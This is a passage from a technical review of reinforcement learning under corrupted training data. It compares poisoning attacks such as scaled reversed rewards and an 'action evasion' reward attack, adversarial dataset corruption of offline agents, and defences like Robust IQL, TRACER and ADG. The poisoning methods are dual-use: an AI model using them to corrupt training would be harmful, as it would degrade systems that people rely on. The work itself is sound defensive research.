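Zhang and colleagues tested FPG on six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using three random seeds. In 1% of the episodes, they reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by a scale between 1 and 64, choosing the most damaging scale for each algorithm. Plain TRPO learned well from clean data but failed on every task under attack. FPG performed as well as TRPO did on clean data, both with and without the attack.

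TRPO always did worst at a scale of 64, the largest tested. On Humanoid, the hardest task, TRPO withstood scales of 1, 2 and 4 but failed at large ones, while FPG held up at every scale. FPG's filter also caught a larger share of the false data as the scale increased.

Simple averages explain much of this pattern. If 1% of otherwise typical episodes have reversed rewards, the average reward signal is its true size multiplied by (0.99 − 0.01 × scale). This multiplier is 0.95 at a scale of 4 and 0.35 at 64, and it turns negative above 99. In a separate run at a scale of 100, the simulated half-cheetah trained with TRPO learned to run backwards. At 64, the signal still has the right sign on average, but it reverses in any batch where more than about 1.5% of the episodes have reversed rewards.

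Small perturbations are a weak test of robustness. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) reports that training PPO, another policy gradient method, on the half-cheetah task with disturbed rewards may even improve its performance in the clean environment.

Huge reversed rewards are also the easiest corruption for an outlier filter to detect. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) called the attack weak and warned that testing against it can give a false sense of security. In their "action evasion" attack, the adversary picks a random policy and penalises the agent whenever it acts like that policy. The agent soon avoids those actions, so the adversary rarely has to interfere again. They trained TD3, a deep actor-critic algorithm, on the Hopper task, with corruption in at most 1% of time steps. The best policy had a return of 3,502 without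 an attack, 3,157 with reversed rewards and 159 with action evasion.

This comparison is not entirely fair to Zhang and colleagues. Xu and colleagues reversed the rewards without enlarging them, and they altered every reward until the budget ran out, so all the corruption fell in the first 1% of training. Action evasion can also affect far more than 1% of the episodes, which the theorem does not allow. But its penalties on Hopper were only 25 per step, about six times the typical reward range, and Xu and colleagues did not test it against FPG. It is unclear whether the filter would catch penalties of that size.

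### The bound at 1% corruption

The theorem for bounded rewards can be checked at the corruption rate of the experiment, ε = 0.01, with the common discount factor γ = 0.99. Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1−γ) = 100, and no gap can exceed 100 either. Setting W, |A| and κ to 1 and ignoring constants, the bound is

√(0.01 / 0.01³) = 100

Even with two actions, the fewest that leave an agent anything to learn, the bound is 141. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the agent learning the worst possible policy.

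Setting W = 1 also makes the bound look tighter than it is. The features have length at most 1, so no Q-value can exceed W. If Q-values reach 100, W must be at least 100 and the bound is about 14,000. For any W, the bound with two actions is 141 times the largest gap that W permits. It becomes informative only when fewer than one episode in two million is corrupted. The code used γ = 0.995, which loosens the bound further.

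For unbounded rewards, the corresponding bound is about 3,200 even when W, |A| and κ are all 1 and the rewards have no noise. The lower bound of Zhang and colleagues shows only that a loss of 0.5 is unavoidable on some problem.

So the theorem does not explain why FPG performed well. Zhang and colleagues treat TRPO's tolerance of small scales as verifying their result on natural policy gradient, but the theorem would have been equally consistent with TRPO failing. The experiment does support the filtering mechanism, since FPG and TRPO differ only in the filter and the filter did remove false data.

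The guarantee is weaker still without the assumption about starting states. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a version that does its own exploration, which has a gap of order d²ε^(1/7) for d features. Reducing that gap to a tenth would require reducing corruption by a factor of ten million.

### Uncertainty weighting with ten networks

The offline algorithm of Ye and colleagues gives less weight to isolated records. Their neural version, UWMSG, builds on MSG, an offline method that trains several Q-networks (ten in these experiments), each on its own Bellman targets. MSG's policy favours actions for which the networks' estimates have a high mean and a low spread (standard deviation). UWMSG also divides each record's squared error by σ², where σ is the spread multiplied by a ratio μ, then clipped to between 1 and 10.

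| | Theorem | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Function class | Contains every exact Bellman target | Networks with three layers of 256 units |
| Data | Distinguish any two functions in the class | Standard datasets for simulated robots |
| Uncertainty of a record | Largest disagreement over all pairs of functions | Spread of ten networks |
| σ² | Proportional to the uncertainty | Proportional to the square of the spread, up to 100 |
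| Computing the weights | Repeated until they settle | One pass |
| Total corruption ζ | Known | Replaced by μ, which the user tunes |

Ye and colleagues justify using the spread with a result about linear regression. If the noise is Gaussian, the standard deviation of the fitted prediction equals the usual linear measure of uncertainty, which under mild conditions is close to the largest disagreement in the theorem. No such result covers neural networks. If ten networks have all memorised the same false reward, their predictions have little spread, and the record keeps its full weight.

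The experiments used three robot tasks and four kinds of corruption, which affected 10% to 30% of the records. Random attacks replaced rewards with random numbers or added noise to next states. Adversarial attacks multiplied rewards by −3 or −5, or moved next states towards ones with lower values under a trained Q-function. The table gives the average return and standard deviation over ten seeds, with UWMSG first and unweighted MSG second.

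| Corruption | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 7,300 ± 169; 4,340 ± 3,959 | 2,190 ± 603; 539 ± 535 | 2,021 ± 889; 1,600 ± 815 |
| Random next states | 1,425 ± 1,660; 213 ± 793 | 2,279 ± 706; 2,123 ± 822 | 2,116 ± 619; 1,553 ± 533 |
| Adversarial rewards | 1,017 ± 504; 243 ± 339 | 1,433 ± 592; 606 ± 311 | 751 ± 73; 651 ± 58 |
| Adversarial next states | 4,144 ± 1,438; −87 ± 1,056 | 946 ± 300; 506 ± 176 | 931 ± 228; 718 ± 204 |

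UWMSG had a higher average than MSG in all twelve settings. Its overall average was 2,212.8, against 1,083.6 for MSG, an improvement of 104%. But HalfCheetah dominates the overall average because its returns are much higher than those on the other tasks. Two HalfCheetah settings, random rewards and adversarial next states, account for more than half of the total gain. On Walker2d and Hopper alone, the improvement is 53%.

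Several results were also poor in absolute terms. On Hopper, UWMSG's return was 751, less than a fifth of the roughly 4,000 that Xu and colleagues give as the highest return for that task. On HalfCheetah with random next states, the standard deviation was larger than the average, so the outcome depended heavily on the seed. With random rewards on HalfCheetah, SAC-N, an offline method without uncertainty weights, scored 7,358, slightly more than UWMSG, although it learned almost nothing in most other settings.

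### How much of the gain the theorem explains

The bound of Ye and colleagues is also too loose for these experiments. In the adversarial-reward test on HalfCheetah, the attack multiplied 20% of the rewards by −3, shifting each of them by four times its size. The theorem requires rewards to be scaled so that no episode totals more than 1. If the recorded episodes earned even a tenth of that maximum, the corruption per episode, ζ/n, would be 0.2 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.08. The corruption term in the linear bound is dζ/n, where d is the number of features. It exceeds the largest possible loss once there are 13 features, and the last hidden layer of these networks has 256 units.

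A theorem can still be useful if it predicts how to set up the algorithm, but here someone who knew ζ could not work out μ from it. In the theorem, a larger ζ calls for stronger down-weighting, which in the code means a larger μ. Ye and colleagues chose μ separately for each setting from five values. They estimated that ζ on Walker2d was 15 times as large for random rewards as for adversarial ones, yet they chose a smaller μ for random rewards, 0.3 instead of 0.5. This does not contradict the theorem, because the estimates of ζ are rough and the spread of the networks may itself grow with corruption. Someone who had only the corrupted dataset also could not choose μ by comparing returns in a clean environment.

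The experiments also did not test whether the weights stop an adversary from concentrating its corruption on isolated records, which is what the weights are supposed to do best. All four attacks picked their records at random.

Down-weighting can also help for reasons unrelated to corruption. In *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2021) reduced the influence of state–action pairs unlike those in the dataset and found that training became much more stable in the general offline setting. Their weights depend on the uncertainty at the next state and action, whereas UWMSG's depend on the uncertainty at the recorded pair. Still, part of UWMSG's advantage over MSG could come from the same stabilising effect.

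Ye and colleagues found that returns fell steadily as they corrupted more records. This is consistent with their theory, but also with almost any other. A sharper test would compare attacks on isolated records with attacks of the same total size on common ones. If the proof describes what happens in the networks, weighting should help much more against the attacks on isolated records.

### Larger networks

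FPG is hard to scale mainly because SEVER requires so much computation. SEVER has to find the main direction of variation in a matrix with one row per time step and one column per network weight. A batch in the experiments had 25,000 time steps, so a network with 10,000 weights gives a matrix of 250 million numbers. A language model with 7 billion weights would give a matrix of 175 trillion. Zhang and colleagues left two problems open: finding a more efficient method and determining whether PPO could be made robust in the same way.

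PPO's usual clipping may already provide some of the protection that a robust estimator would. PPO clips several quantities during training to prevent large updates. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) removed the clipping and used a robust estimate of the gradient instead. On seven MuJoCo tasks, this version performed nearly as well as ordinary PPO and much better than PPO with neither clipping nor the robust estimate. The method was designed to handle the extreme gradients of ordinary training, so the result does not show how either version would perform against an adversary.

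Later theoretical work has mostly stayed with small or linear problems. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies robust averages to gradients when the environment responds to the agent's policy, but its gradients have one entry per state or state–action pair. Tran and colleagues report no experiments with their algorithms for sparse problems. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) changes the optimiser rather than the weights on the data, so that training looks for solutions where small changes to the network barely affect the loss. This improved two offline algorithms, one of them designed for corruption, on corrupted robot datasets.

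Spectral filtering does not appear to have been applied to language models, but simpler corrections have. Most are for GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and gives each an "advantage", its reward relative to the group's average. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) assumes that a checker randomly accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. In a variant of GRPO, these errors multiply the average gradient by one minus the sum of the two error rates, so rates of 10% and 20% leave 70% of the gradient. Estimating the rates and correcting for them raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding. The correction relies on this randomness, whereas FPG allows an adversary to choose the errors.

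*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is closer to uncertainty weighting. It re-weights each answer's contribution to the gradient according to how errors in the reward model could affect it. Guarding against the worst case for the group as a whole fails because advantages are measured from the group's average. They therefore add up to zero whatever the errors in the reward model, so the worst case of their sum is also zero.

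## How do deep agents fail when their training data are corrupted?

Most deep agents have no defence against corruption, because their designers assumed clean data. Yang and colleagues tested several standard offline algorithms by training them on corrupted data from three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. They took the original data from the "medium-replay" datasets in D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets. The medium-replay datasets record another agent's training, including its clumsy early attempts.

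### Five standard agents on altered data

In each test, Yang and colleagues altered one element (state, action, reward or next state) in 30% of the transitions. They added random noise to states and actions, shifting every coordinate by up to one standard deviation. Small random changes to rewards had done little harm, so they replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30 (even the best Hopper policies earn only about 4 per step). They then evaluated the trained agents in the clean environment.

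The agents differ in how far they trust their own value estimates:

- Behaviour cloning has no value estimates. It learns to copy the recorded actions.
- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) also copies recorded actions, but gives more weight to those that its value estimates favour.
- Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data.
- EDAC, like MSG from the previous section, avoids actions on which its several Q-networks disagree.

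In the table, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The losses are average percentage drops from each agent's score on clean data.

| Agent | Score, random corruption | Loss | Score, adversarial corruption | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
| CQL | 35.5 | 42.3% | 26.6 | 66.8% |
| MSG | 17.0 | 61.5% | 13.7 | 69.9% |
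| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |

For the adversarial tests, Yang and colleagues first trained an EDAC agent on clean data. They then searched within one standard deviation of each true record for the state, action or next state to which this agent assigned the lowest value. For rewards, they reversed the sign.

Cloning is less robust than its 0.4% suggests. It does not use rewards or next states, so the half of the tests that corrupted them could not affect it. Random noise in the actions also largely averages out, because it is as likely to push an action up as down. When the adversary chose the false actions, cloning's score fell from 23.8 to 11.6. Its scores are low in any case because it copies mediocre behaviour along with the good. When half of the records came from an expert, cloning scored 69.3 under random corruption, compared with 81.5 for IQL, 64.2 for CQL and 19.4 for EDAC.

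The table breaks the scores down by altered element, averaged over the three robots. Each cell shows the score under random corruption, then under adversarial corruption.

| Altered element | Cloning | IQL | CQL | MSG | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 21.5; 22.9 | 33.5; 34.4 | 23.7; 48.3 | 2.1; 6.7 | 1.0; 12.4 |
| Actions | 25.7; 11.6 | 63.3; 31.0 | 50.8; 19.0 | 38.3; 21.9 | 77.1; 33.4 |
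| Rewards | 23.8; 23.8 | 59.1; 57.8 | 57.6; 38.3 | 20.3; 26.6 | 15.2; 39.6 |
| Next states | 23.8; 23.8 | 18.6; 9.3 | 9.9; 1.0 | 7.2; −0.3 | 0.7; 1.2 |

Of the five agents, EDAC did best when the actions were noisy, but it was close to useless when the states or next states were noisy. When the next states were false, every agent that learns values did worse than behavior cloning.

Adversarial attacks on states did less harm than random noise to all five agents, probably because the state that one trained agent values least is not necessarily the one that misleads another agent most. An adversary that tailored its attacks to the learning algorithm could do more damage than these attacks did.

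On Walker2d, EDAC and MSG were already highly sensitive when only 10% of the states, rewards or next states were corrupted. When Yang and colleagues doubled the size of the adversarial changes on Walker2d and Hopper, IQL lost its lead to CQL, scoring 20.8 against 23.6. Decision Transformer, which predicts each action from a stretch of the preceding trajectory, beat IQL in the main tests, narrowly under random corruption (46.0 against 43.6) and clearly under adversarial corruption (42.7 against 33.1). But it scored only 10.3 on Walker2d with noisy actions. *ADG* (2025), which uses the same 30% corruption rate, reports that corruption does more harm when data are scarce.

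Rankings can also change with the amount of corruption. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) tested newer offline agents on two tasks, moving a cube and steering a four-legged robot through a maze, after replacing 20%, 30% or 40% of the data collector's intended actions with random ones. In the maze, the older method ReBRAC did better than the new method, DriftQL, at the lower rates, but DriftQL overtook it at 40%. This is a milder problem than false records because, if the robot carried out the random actions, the data accurately describe what happened and only the behaviour policy is worse.

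### Why false next states do so much damage

Corrupting the next state s′ can change the Bellman target, r + γV(s′), much more than corrupting the reward r, because V(s′) estimates the discounted sum of all future rewards. An error in r shifts the target only by the size of that error. For example, with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 3 per step, a good state is worth about 300. Replacing one reward with a number between −30 and 30 shifts the target by at most 33, but replacing the next state with one whose estimated value is zero shifts it by almost 300.

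The value estimate at a corrupted next state is also likely to be poor. Random noise in every joint angle and speed can produce a posture that the robot would never adopt. IQL fits V only at the starting state of each transition, so when only the next states are corrupted, the value network never trains on these postures and has to extrapolate.

Yang and colleagues examined 2,048 Bellman targets after training IQL and found that false next states gave the targets heavy tails, with extreme values much more common than in a normal distribution. They measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. False next states raised the kurtosis far above its level on clean data, but false rewards did not.

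Heavy-tailed errors are a problem for least squares because squaring gives the largest errors the most influence. Suppose that the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for 98% of the targets and 10 for the other 2%. The kurtosis is then about 68, and the 2% account for two thirds of the total squared error. Much of the training therefore goes toward fitting a few meaningless targets.

Datasets that produced heavier tails generally led to lower returns. This correlation alone doesn't show that the tails cause the failures, but IQL also did much better on data with false next states when it used the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors. Yang and colleagues include this change in Robust IQL, their repaired version of the algorithm.

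### How pessimism can backfire

Theoretical results support pessimism when offline data are clean. Deep agents often approximate it by training several Q-networks and using the lowest estimate. IQL uses two networks. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the lower estimate is on average 0.56σ below the mean of the two.

This penalty feeds into the next round of Bellman targets, so it accumulates. With γ = 0.99 and a constant σ, the values end up about 56σ too low. But if σ grows with the values, they may never settle. For example, if the values have become negative and σ is 5% of their size, each round multiplies them by 0.99 × 1.028, or about 1.018, ignoring rewards. After 100 rounds they are about six times as far below zero and still falling.

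Yang and colleagues observed a collapse of this kind on Hopper. With false next states, IQL's value estimates diverged in the negative direction, and it scored 1.3. Using a single Q-network, instead of taking the lower estimate from two, improved the result. But in most of the tests with false states, actions or rewards, the single network did notably worse than two. The two networks' estimates tend to differ more on false records, so taking the lower one reduces the influence of those records on the policy.

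These failures do not contradict the offline theorems described earlier. The algorithms in those theorems are also pessimistic, but they use a penalty large enough to cover the corruption and limit the influence of false records on the regression. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues also clips every value to the possible range, which stops its estimates from falling without limit, whereas IQL's loss functions contain no such limit.

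The minimum may also explain part of EDAC's and MSG's poor results, but Yang and colleagues tested its effect only in IQL. EDAC and MSG also choose actions differently from IQL, and that seems to matter more.

### Why imitation holds up better

IQL trains its policy to maximise the average of

exp(β · A(s, a)) · log π(a | s)

over the recorded states and actions. The advantage, A = Q − V, measures how much better an action appears than the state's estimated value. False values can therefore change how closely the policy copies a recorded action, but they cannot directly recommend an action that the dataset does not contain. The weights can still go badly wrong. With β = 3, the setting in these experiments, an error of 0.5 in the advantage changes a record's weight by a factor of about 4.5.

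A policy that maximizes the Q-value can choose any action, including those for which the network's estimate is far too high. Pessimistic methods are meant to prevent this by lowering the estimates for uncertain actions, but they estimate that uncertainty from the same corrupted data.

Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on Hopper and Walker2d, corrupting each of the four elements in 10% of the transitions. When they kept IQL's way of learning values but trained the policy to maximise Q, the score fell almost to zero, well below that of cloning. When they instead kept the weighted imitation and simplified the way IQL learns values, the agent lost only part of its performance. For IQL, at least, most of the robustness comes from the imitation step.

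### What the bound for IQL covers

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound for IQL. Let N be the number of records, R the largest possible reward, ζ the cumulative corruption and M the coverage ratio. Here M means that the policies IQL tries to imitate visit no state–action pair more than M times as often as it appears in the data. Corruption then lowers the value of the learned policy by at most

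(2R/(1−γ)²) · √(Mζ/N)

plus two imitation errors, one for clean and one for corrupted data. These measure how imperfectly the network copies the policy it is aiming for, and they usually shrink as the dataset grows.

The proof depends on the exponential weights. With β = 1, IQL's target policy is the behaviour policy with each action's probability multiplied by exp(A), where A is the action's advantage, and then rescaled. Corruption can change an action's recorded frequency, its advantage or both. This multiplies the action's probability by a factor whose logarithm is bounded by that record's contribution to ζ. Adding up these logarithms bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Converting this bound into a difference in action probabilities takes a square root, which gives the √ζ.

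This bound compares the learned policy with the one IQL would have learned from clean data, whereas the earlier offline bounds compare it with the best policy. It also assumes that IQL has already found the optimal value function V*, so it does not cover how false next states corrupt the Bellman targets during learning. To justify the assumption, Yang and colleagues show that Huber regression can recover V* from heavy-tailed targets, but their argument requires a table of values, unlimited data, and errors that average to zero, and an adversary would choose errors that do not.

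With γ = 0.99 and R = M = 1, the bound is 20,000 · √(ζ/N), but no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if ζ is below N/40,000. Yang and colleagues conclude that IQL is robust when ζ grows more slowly than N, but their experiments corrupt a fixed 30% of the data.

The bound is even looser for false next states, because ζ measures each alteration by the largest difference it could make under any possible value function. In a deterministic environment, moving a next state slightly therefore counts as 100, the same as moving it to the far end of the state space. Altering 30% of the next states gives a bound of about 155,000. The bound is consistent with the experimental finding that weighted imitation is fairly robust, but it can't explain how robust IQL was in any of the experiments.

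### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Sometimes false rewards do no harm, even when every reward is false. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 offline agents. For most of them, they replaced every reward in the training data with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. The table shows scores for ATAC, a pessimistic deep algorithm.

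| Dataset | Cloning | True rewards | Zeros | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |

On the Hopper medium data, which come from a single moderately good policy, ATAC did better when trained with any of the wrong rewards than with the right ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct". A pessimistic agent gives very low values to actions that lead outside the data, so it learns mainly to stay in situations that the data cover. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the agent must keep hopping to stay within the data for long.

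This works even if the recorded reward is −1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, hopping forever is worth −100, and the lowest value ATAC permits is −200. If the agent assigns that lowest value to leaving the data, falling after ten steps is worth about −190, so the agent keeps hopping.

Survival amounts to good behaviour only on some datasets. Li and colleagues call data positively biased if every policy that stays within the data and nearly maximises the wrong reward also does well on the true one. Data from an optimal policy have this property, since the only way to stay within them is to act optimally. Data in which longer episodes come from better behaviour, such as Hopper medium, also have it. The medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d contain many ways to stay upright, some much better than others, so the agent needs correct rewards to choose among them. All HalfCheetah episodes last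 1,000 steps, so length does not indicate quality. Most agents trained on wrong rewards there did no better than behaviour cloning.

More varied data can therefore make an agent more sensitive to false rewards, even though they help when the rewards are correct. The usual advice to collect the most diverse data possible may not hold when rewards are corrupted.

Two features of the experiments make the results hard to interpret for some agents. When using wrong rewards on Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues removed the final transition of every fall, because otherwise falling would have counted as staying within the data. This hardly affected ATAC, but on Hopper medium-replay it cut IQL's score from 61.0 to 6.1 even with the true rewards. IQL's scores of 1.5 to 16.5 there with wrong rewards are therefore weak evidence of how sensitive it is to rewards. For every algorithm except Decision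 Transformer, Li and colleagues also tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each wrong reward, using performance in the real task, which someone who had only the wrong rewards could not do.

These findings are compatible with the failures that Yang and colleagues measured. They used medium-replay data, where the bias is weak, and also altered states, actions and next states. The survival instinct requires those elements to be accurate, because the agent uses them to determine where the data end.

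Li and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating an offline algorithm also train it on wrong rewards. Researchers who learn rewards from human preferences now run such checks. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same three wrong rewards to confirm that performance on its datasets depends on the reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) adds a baseline IQL agent trained with every reward set to zero, and warns that offline agents largely ignore rewards when all the data come from experts. Tests of robustness to false rewards need the same baseline, because an agent that does equally well with zero rewards never needed the rewards and so has not resisted their corruption.

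### Noisy and poisoned rewards in online training

An online agent gets no such protection from its data, because it can try any action. If a false reward makes an action look good, the agent will take it. As described in the previous section, TRPO failed on robot tasks when 1% of the episodes had large reversed rewards. Recent experiments with other online agents mostly show smaller performance losses.

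*Robust Gymnasium* added random noise to the observations, actions or rewards of two cooperating agents that each controlled part of a simulated half-cheetah. Two multi-agent versions of PPO got worse in all three cases, even though noisy rewards had sometimes helped a single PPO agent. Noisy rewards can do harm only by affecting what the agents learn. The noise in observations and actions continued during testing, so in those cases the agents may have learned bad policies or been unable to carry out good ones.

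Deliberate poisoning also harms PPO. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), PPO trained for 100 episodes in Miniworld, a simple 3D environment, while different attackers altered its rewards within a limited budget. It earned less under every attack than with clean rewards, and about a third less under the worst one.

Language models can train online too, with a program that rewards answers matching a reference solution. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced increasing shares of the reference solutions with wrong ones, and accuracy in mathematics fell steadily. Even 20–30% wrong solutions caused a measurable loss. When all the solutions were wrong, accuracy was 8.6% to 11.4% lower than with clean data, depending on the benchmark. This decline fits a theorem in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that training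 converges to a strictly worse policy under the paper's model of random checking errors.

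## How well do methods designed for corrupted data work?

Among the standard agents, IQL and Decision Transformer coped best with corrupted data, and most defences build on one of the two. These defences raise scores on simulated robots, often by a lot, but most still have the most trouble with false states. Some common testing practices probably make the methods look better than they would be in use.

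### Limiting the pull of extreme targets

After testing the standard agents, Yang and colleagues made three changes to IQL and called the result Robust IQL. The simplest rescales every coordinate of the states and next states to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Earlier work had found that this makes little difference on clean data, but it helped against all four kinds of corruption.

They also replaced the squared error between the Q-function and its Bellman target with the Huber loss. For an error x and a threshold δ, this is

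ℓ(x) = x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

The slope of this Huber loss never exceeds 1 in magnitude, which limits how much any one record can affect the estimate, however wrong the record is. Suppose 99 records of a state–action pair give a target of 100 and one false record gives −200. Least squares estimates the target as the average, 97, while the Huber loss with δ = 1 gives 99.99.

However, the Huber loss reduces the influence of outlying targets whether they come from false records or rare true ones. In the three-state chain described earlier, the 10% of records at B that falsely led to G gave targets of 9, and the others gave 0. With δ = 1, the Huber loss cuts the estimated value of B from 0.9 to 0.11. If B really did lead to G a tenth of the time, 0.9 would be correct, but the Huber loss would still give 0.11. The simulated robots in these benchmarks move deterministically,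 so tests on them do not reveal this error.

The last change in Robust IQL is to how it makes value estimates pessimistic. IQL uses the lower of two Q-estimates, and its values collapsed when the data contained false next states. Robust IQL trains three or five Q-networks and takes a low quantile of their estimates. If five networks estimate 20, 90, 95, 98 and 100, the minimum is 20 but the 0.25 quantile is 90, so one very low estimate no longer sets the value. Records on which the networks disagree still get lower values, and the policy imitates them less.

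The table shows average scores on the three robots when 30% of the records are false, first for random and then for adversarial corruption.

| Altered element | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|
| States | 33.5; 34.4 | 39.4; 52.2 |
| Actions | 63.3; 31.0 | 72.7; 53.8 |
| Rewards | 59.1; 57.8 | 70.5; 65.0 |
| Next states | 18.6; 9.3 | 57.6; 54.0 |
| Average | 43.6; 33.1 | 60.0; 56.2 |

Robust IQL lost 17.0% of its clean score under random corruption and 22.0% under adversarial corruption, about half as much as IQL in each case. Its main weakness was random noise in the states, where an unmodified Decision Transformer scored 51.1. When Yang and colleagues doubled the size of the adversarial changes to actions, Robust IQL's score on Walker2d fell from 66.1 to 7.9.

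### Deciding which records to trust

The Huber loss limits the influence of any large error, whatever its cause. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced TRACER, which is meant to identify the doubtful records. TRACER replaces each Q-value with a distribution over possible returns. Additional networks predict a record's state, action and reward from that distribution and the other elements of the record. Training penalises the agent if replacing a recorded value with its prediction changes the distribution, so each element is checked against the others. A false element tends to spread the distribution out, which raises its entropy, and TRACER gives less weight to records with high entropy.

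Yang, Wang and colleagues report that TRACER significantly outperformed several earlier methods, whether one element of the data was false or several were. But Xu and Chen point out that methods of this kind assume false data look uncertain or inconsistent, which may not be true. For example, an annotator who always gives the same harmful answer a high reward produces consistent records. A correct record of a rare event may also look uncertain, so the method gives it less weight.

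Decision Transformer does not use Q-functions, so errors cannot spread through Bellman targets. But its input includes the return-to-go, the total reward from the current step to the end of the trajectory, so one false reward changes the input at that step and every earlier one.

*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* adds three defences to this agent and calls it Robust Decision Transformer:

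- **Dropout.** During training, the network randomly blanks 10–20% of the features that represent each input, so it learns not to depend on any one of them. Blanking whole states worked less well, because it discarded too much information.
- **Weighting.** Each action or reward that the network learns to predict gets a weight of exp(−β · error²), where the error is that of the network's current prediction. With β = 1, an error of 0.1 leaves 99% of the weight and an error of 2 leaves less than 2%.
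- **Correction.** Halfway through training, the method starts to replace actions or rewards with its own predictions if their errors are far above average. In a test with false actions, 80–90% of the entries it flagged at that point really were false. The rest were correct entries, which the method would overwrite.

The main tests used a tenth of the usual robot datasets, 1% of the data for a robotic hand, and some small datasets of kitchen tasks. Under random corruption, Robust Decision Transformer scored 57.8 on average, Decision Transformer 45.1, behaviour cloning 31.1 and Robust IQL 29.3. More than half of Robust Decision Transformer's lead over Robust IQL therefore came from Decision Transformer itself rather than the added defences.

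With the full robot datasets, the averages were much closer, at 53.3 and 48.9 for the two transformers and 47.0 for Robust IQL. Robust IQL did best on false actions and rewards but scored only 22.7 on false states, compared with 46.9 for Robust Decision Transformer. Robust IQL was trained for a third of its original training time here and may not have finished learning. The data were also stored as whole trajectories, so each false state appeared again as the next state in the record before it.

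Robust Decision Transformer is still least robust to false states, and its scores fell when many states were false. It does not correct them, because training the network to also predict states lowered its scores on some tasks. In the kitchen tasks, a state has 60 numbers and an action has nine.

### Repairing the dataset first

*ADG* describes a method that also repairs states, and does so before any agent trains on the data. It uses diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove artificial noise. An ordinary diffusion model trained on a partly false dataset soon learns to reproduce the false records too. ADG therefore first adds so much noise to every record that true and false ones look nearly alike. For example, if a false record is off by 1, adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 50 between the true and false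 versions, while a standard deviation of 3 reduces it to about 0.06.

The method then has three steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on the noisy records only. Use it to estimate how much noise each original record already contains, and flag those above a threshold.
2. Train a second diffusion model on the records that remain.
3. Use the second model to restore the flagged records, with the neighbouring steps of the trajectory as context.

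Deleting the false records would be simpler, but even perfect deletion did not fully restore performance, especially in small datasets. Deletion also leaves gaps in trajectories, and Decision Transformer needs complete ones.

Any offline algorithm can train on the repaired data, so the benefit of repair is easy to measure. The table shows average scores before and after repair on twelve datasets with random corruption.

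| Algorithm | False states | False states, actions and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 → 15.4 | 0.9 → 10.2 |
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 |
| Robust IQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 |

When only the states were corrupted, repairing the data made the ordinary Decision Transformer perform as well as Robust Decision Transformer. When all three elements were corrupted, Robust Decision Transformer without repair outperformed the ordinary version with repair.

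Repair sometimes did harm. In a hammering task with adversarial states, it lowered the score of Robust Decision Transformer from 116.6 to 93.4.

### Changing the optimiser

Xu and Chen applied sharpness-aware minimisation to the value network. This method moves the network's weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training away from narrow minima. For a single weight w and ρ = 0.1, moving the weight by ρ from the minimum raises a loss of 50w² from 0 to 0.5, but raises a loss of 0.5w² only to 0.005. Xu and Chen suspect that corrupted data create narrow minima, where a small change in the input can cause a large error in the value.

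They tested the method with false states and with a mixture of false states, actions and rewards. Under random corruption, it raised IQL's average score from 34.5 to 44.4 and Robust IQL's from 34.0 to 39.5. Under adversarial corruption, it raised IQL's average from 22.5 to 36.0 and Robust IQL's from 38.2 to 40.1.

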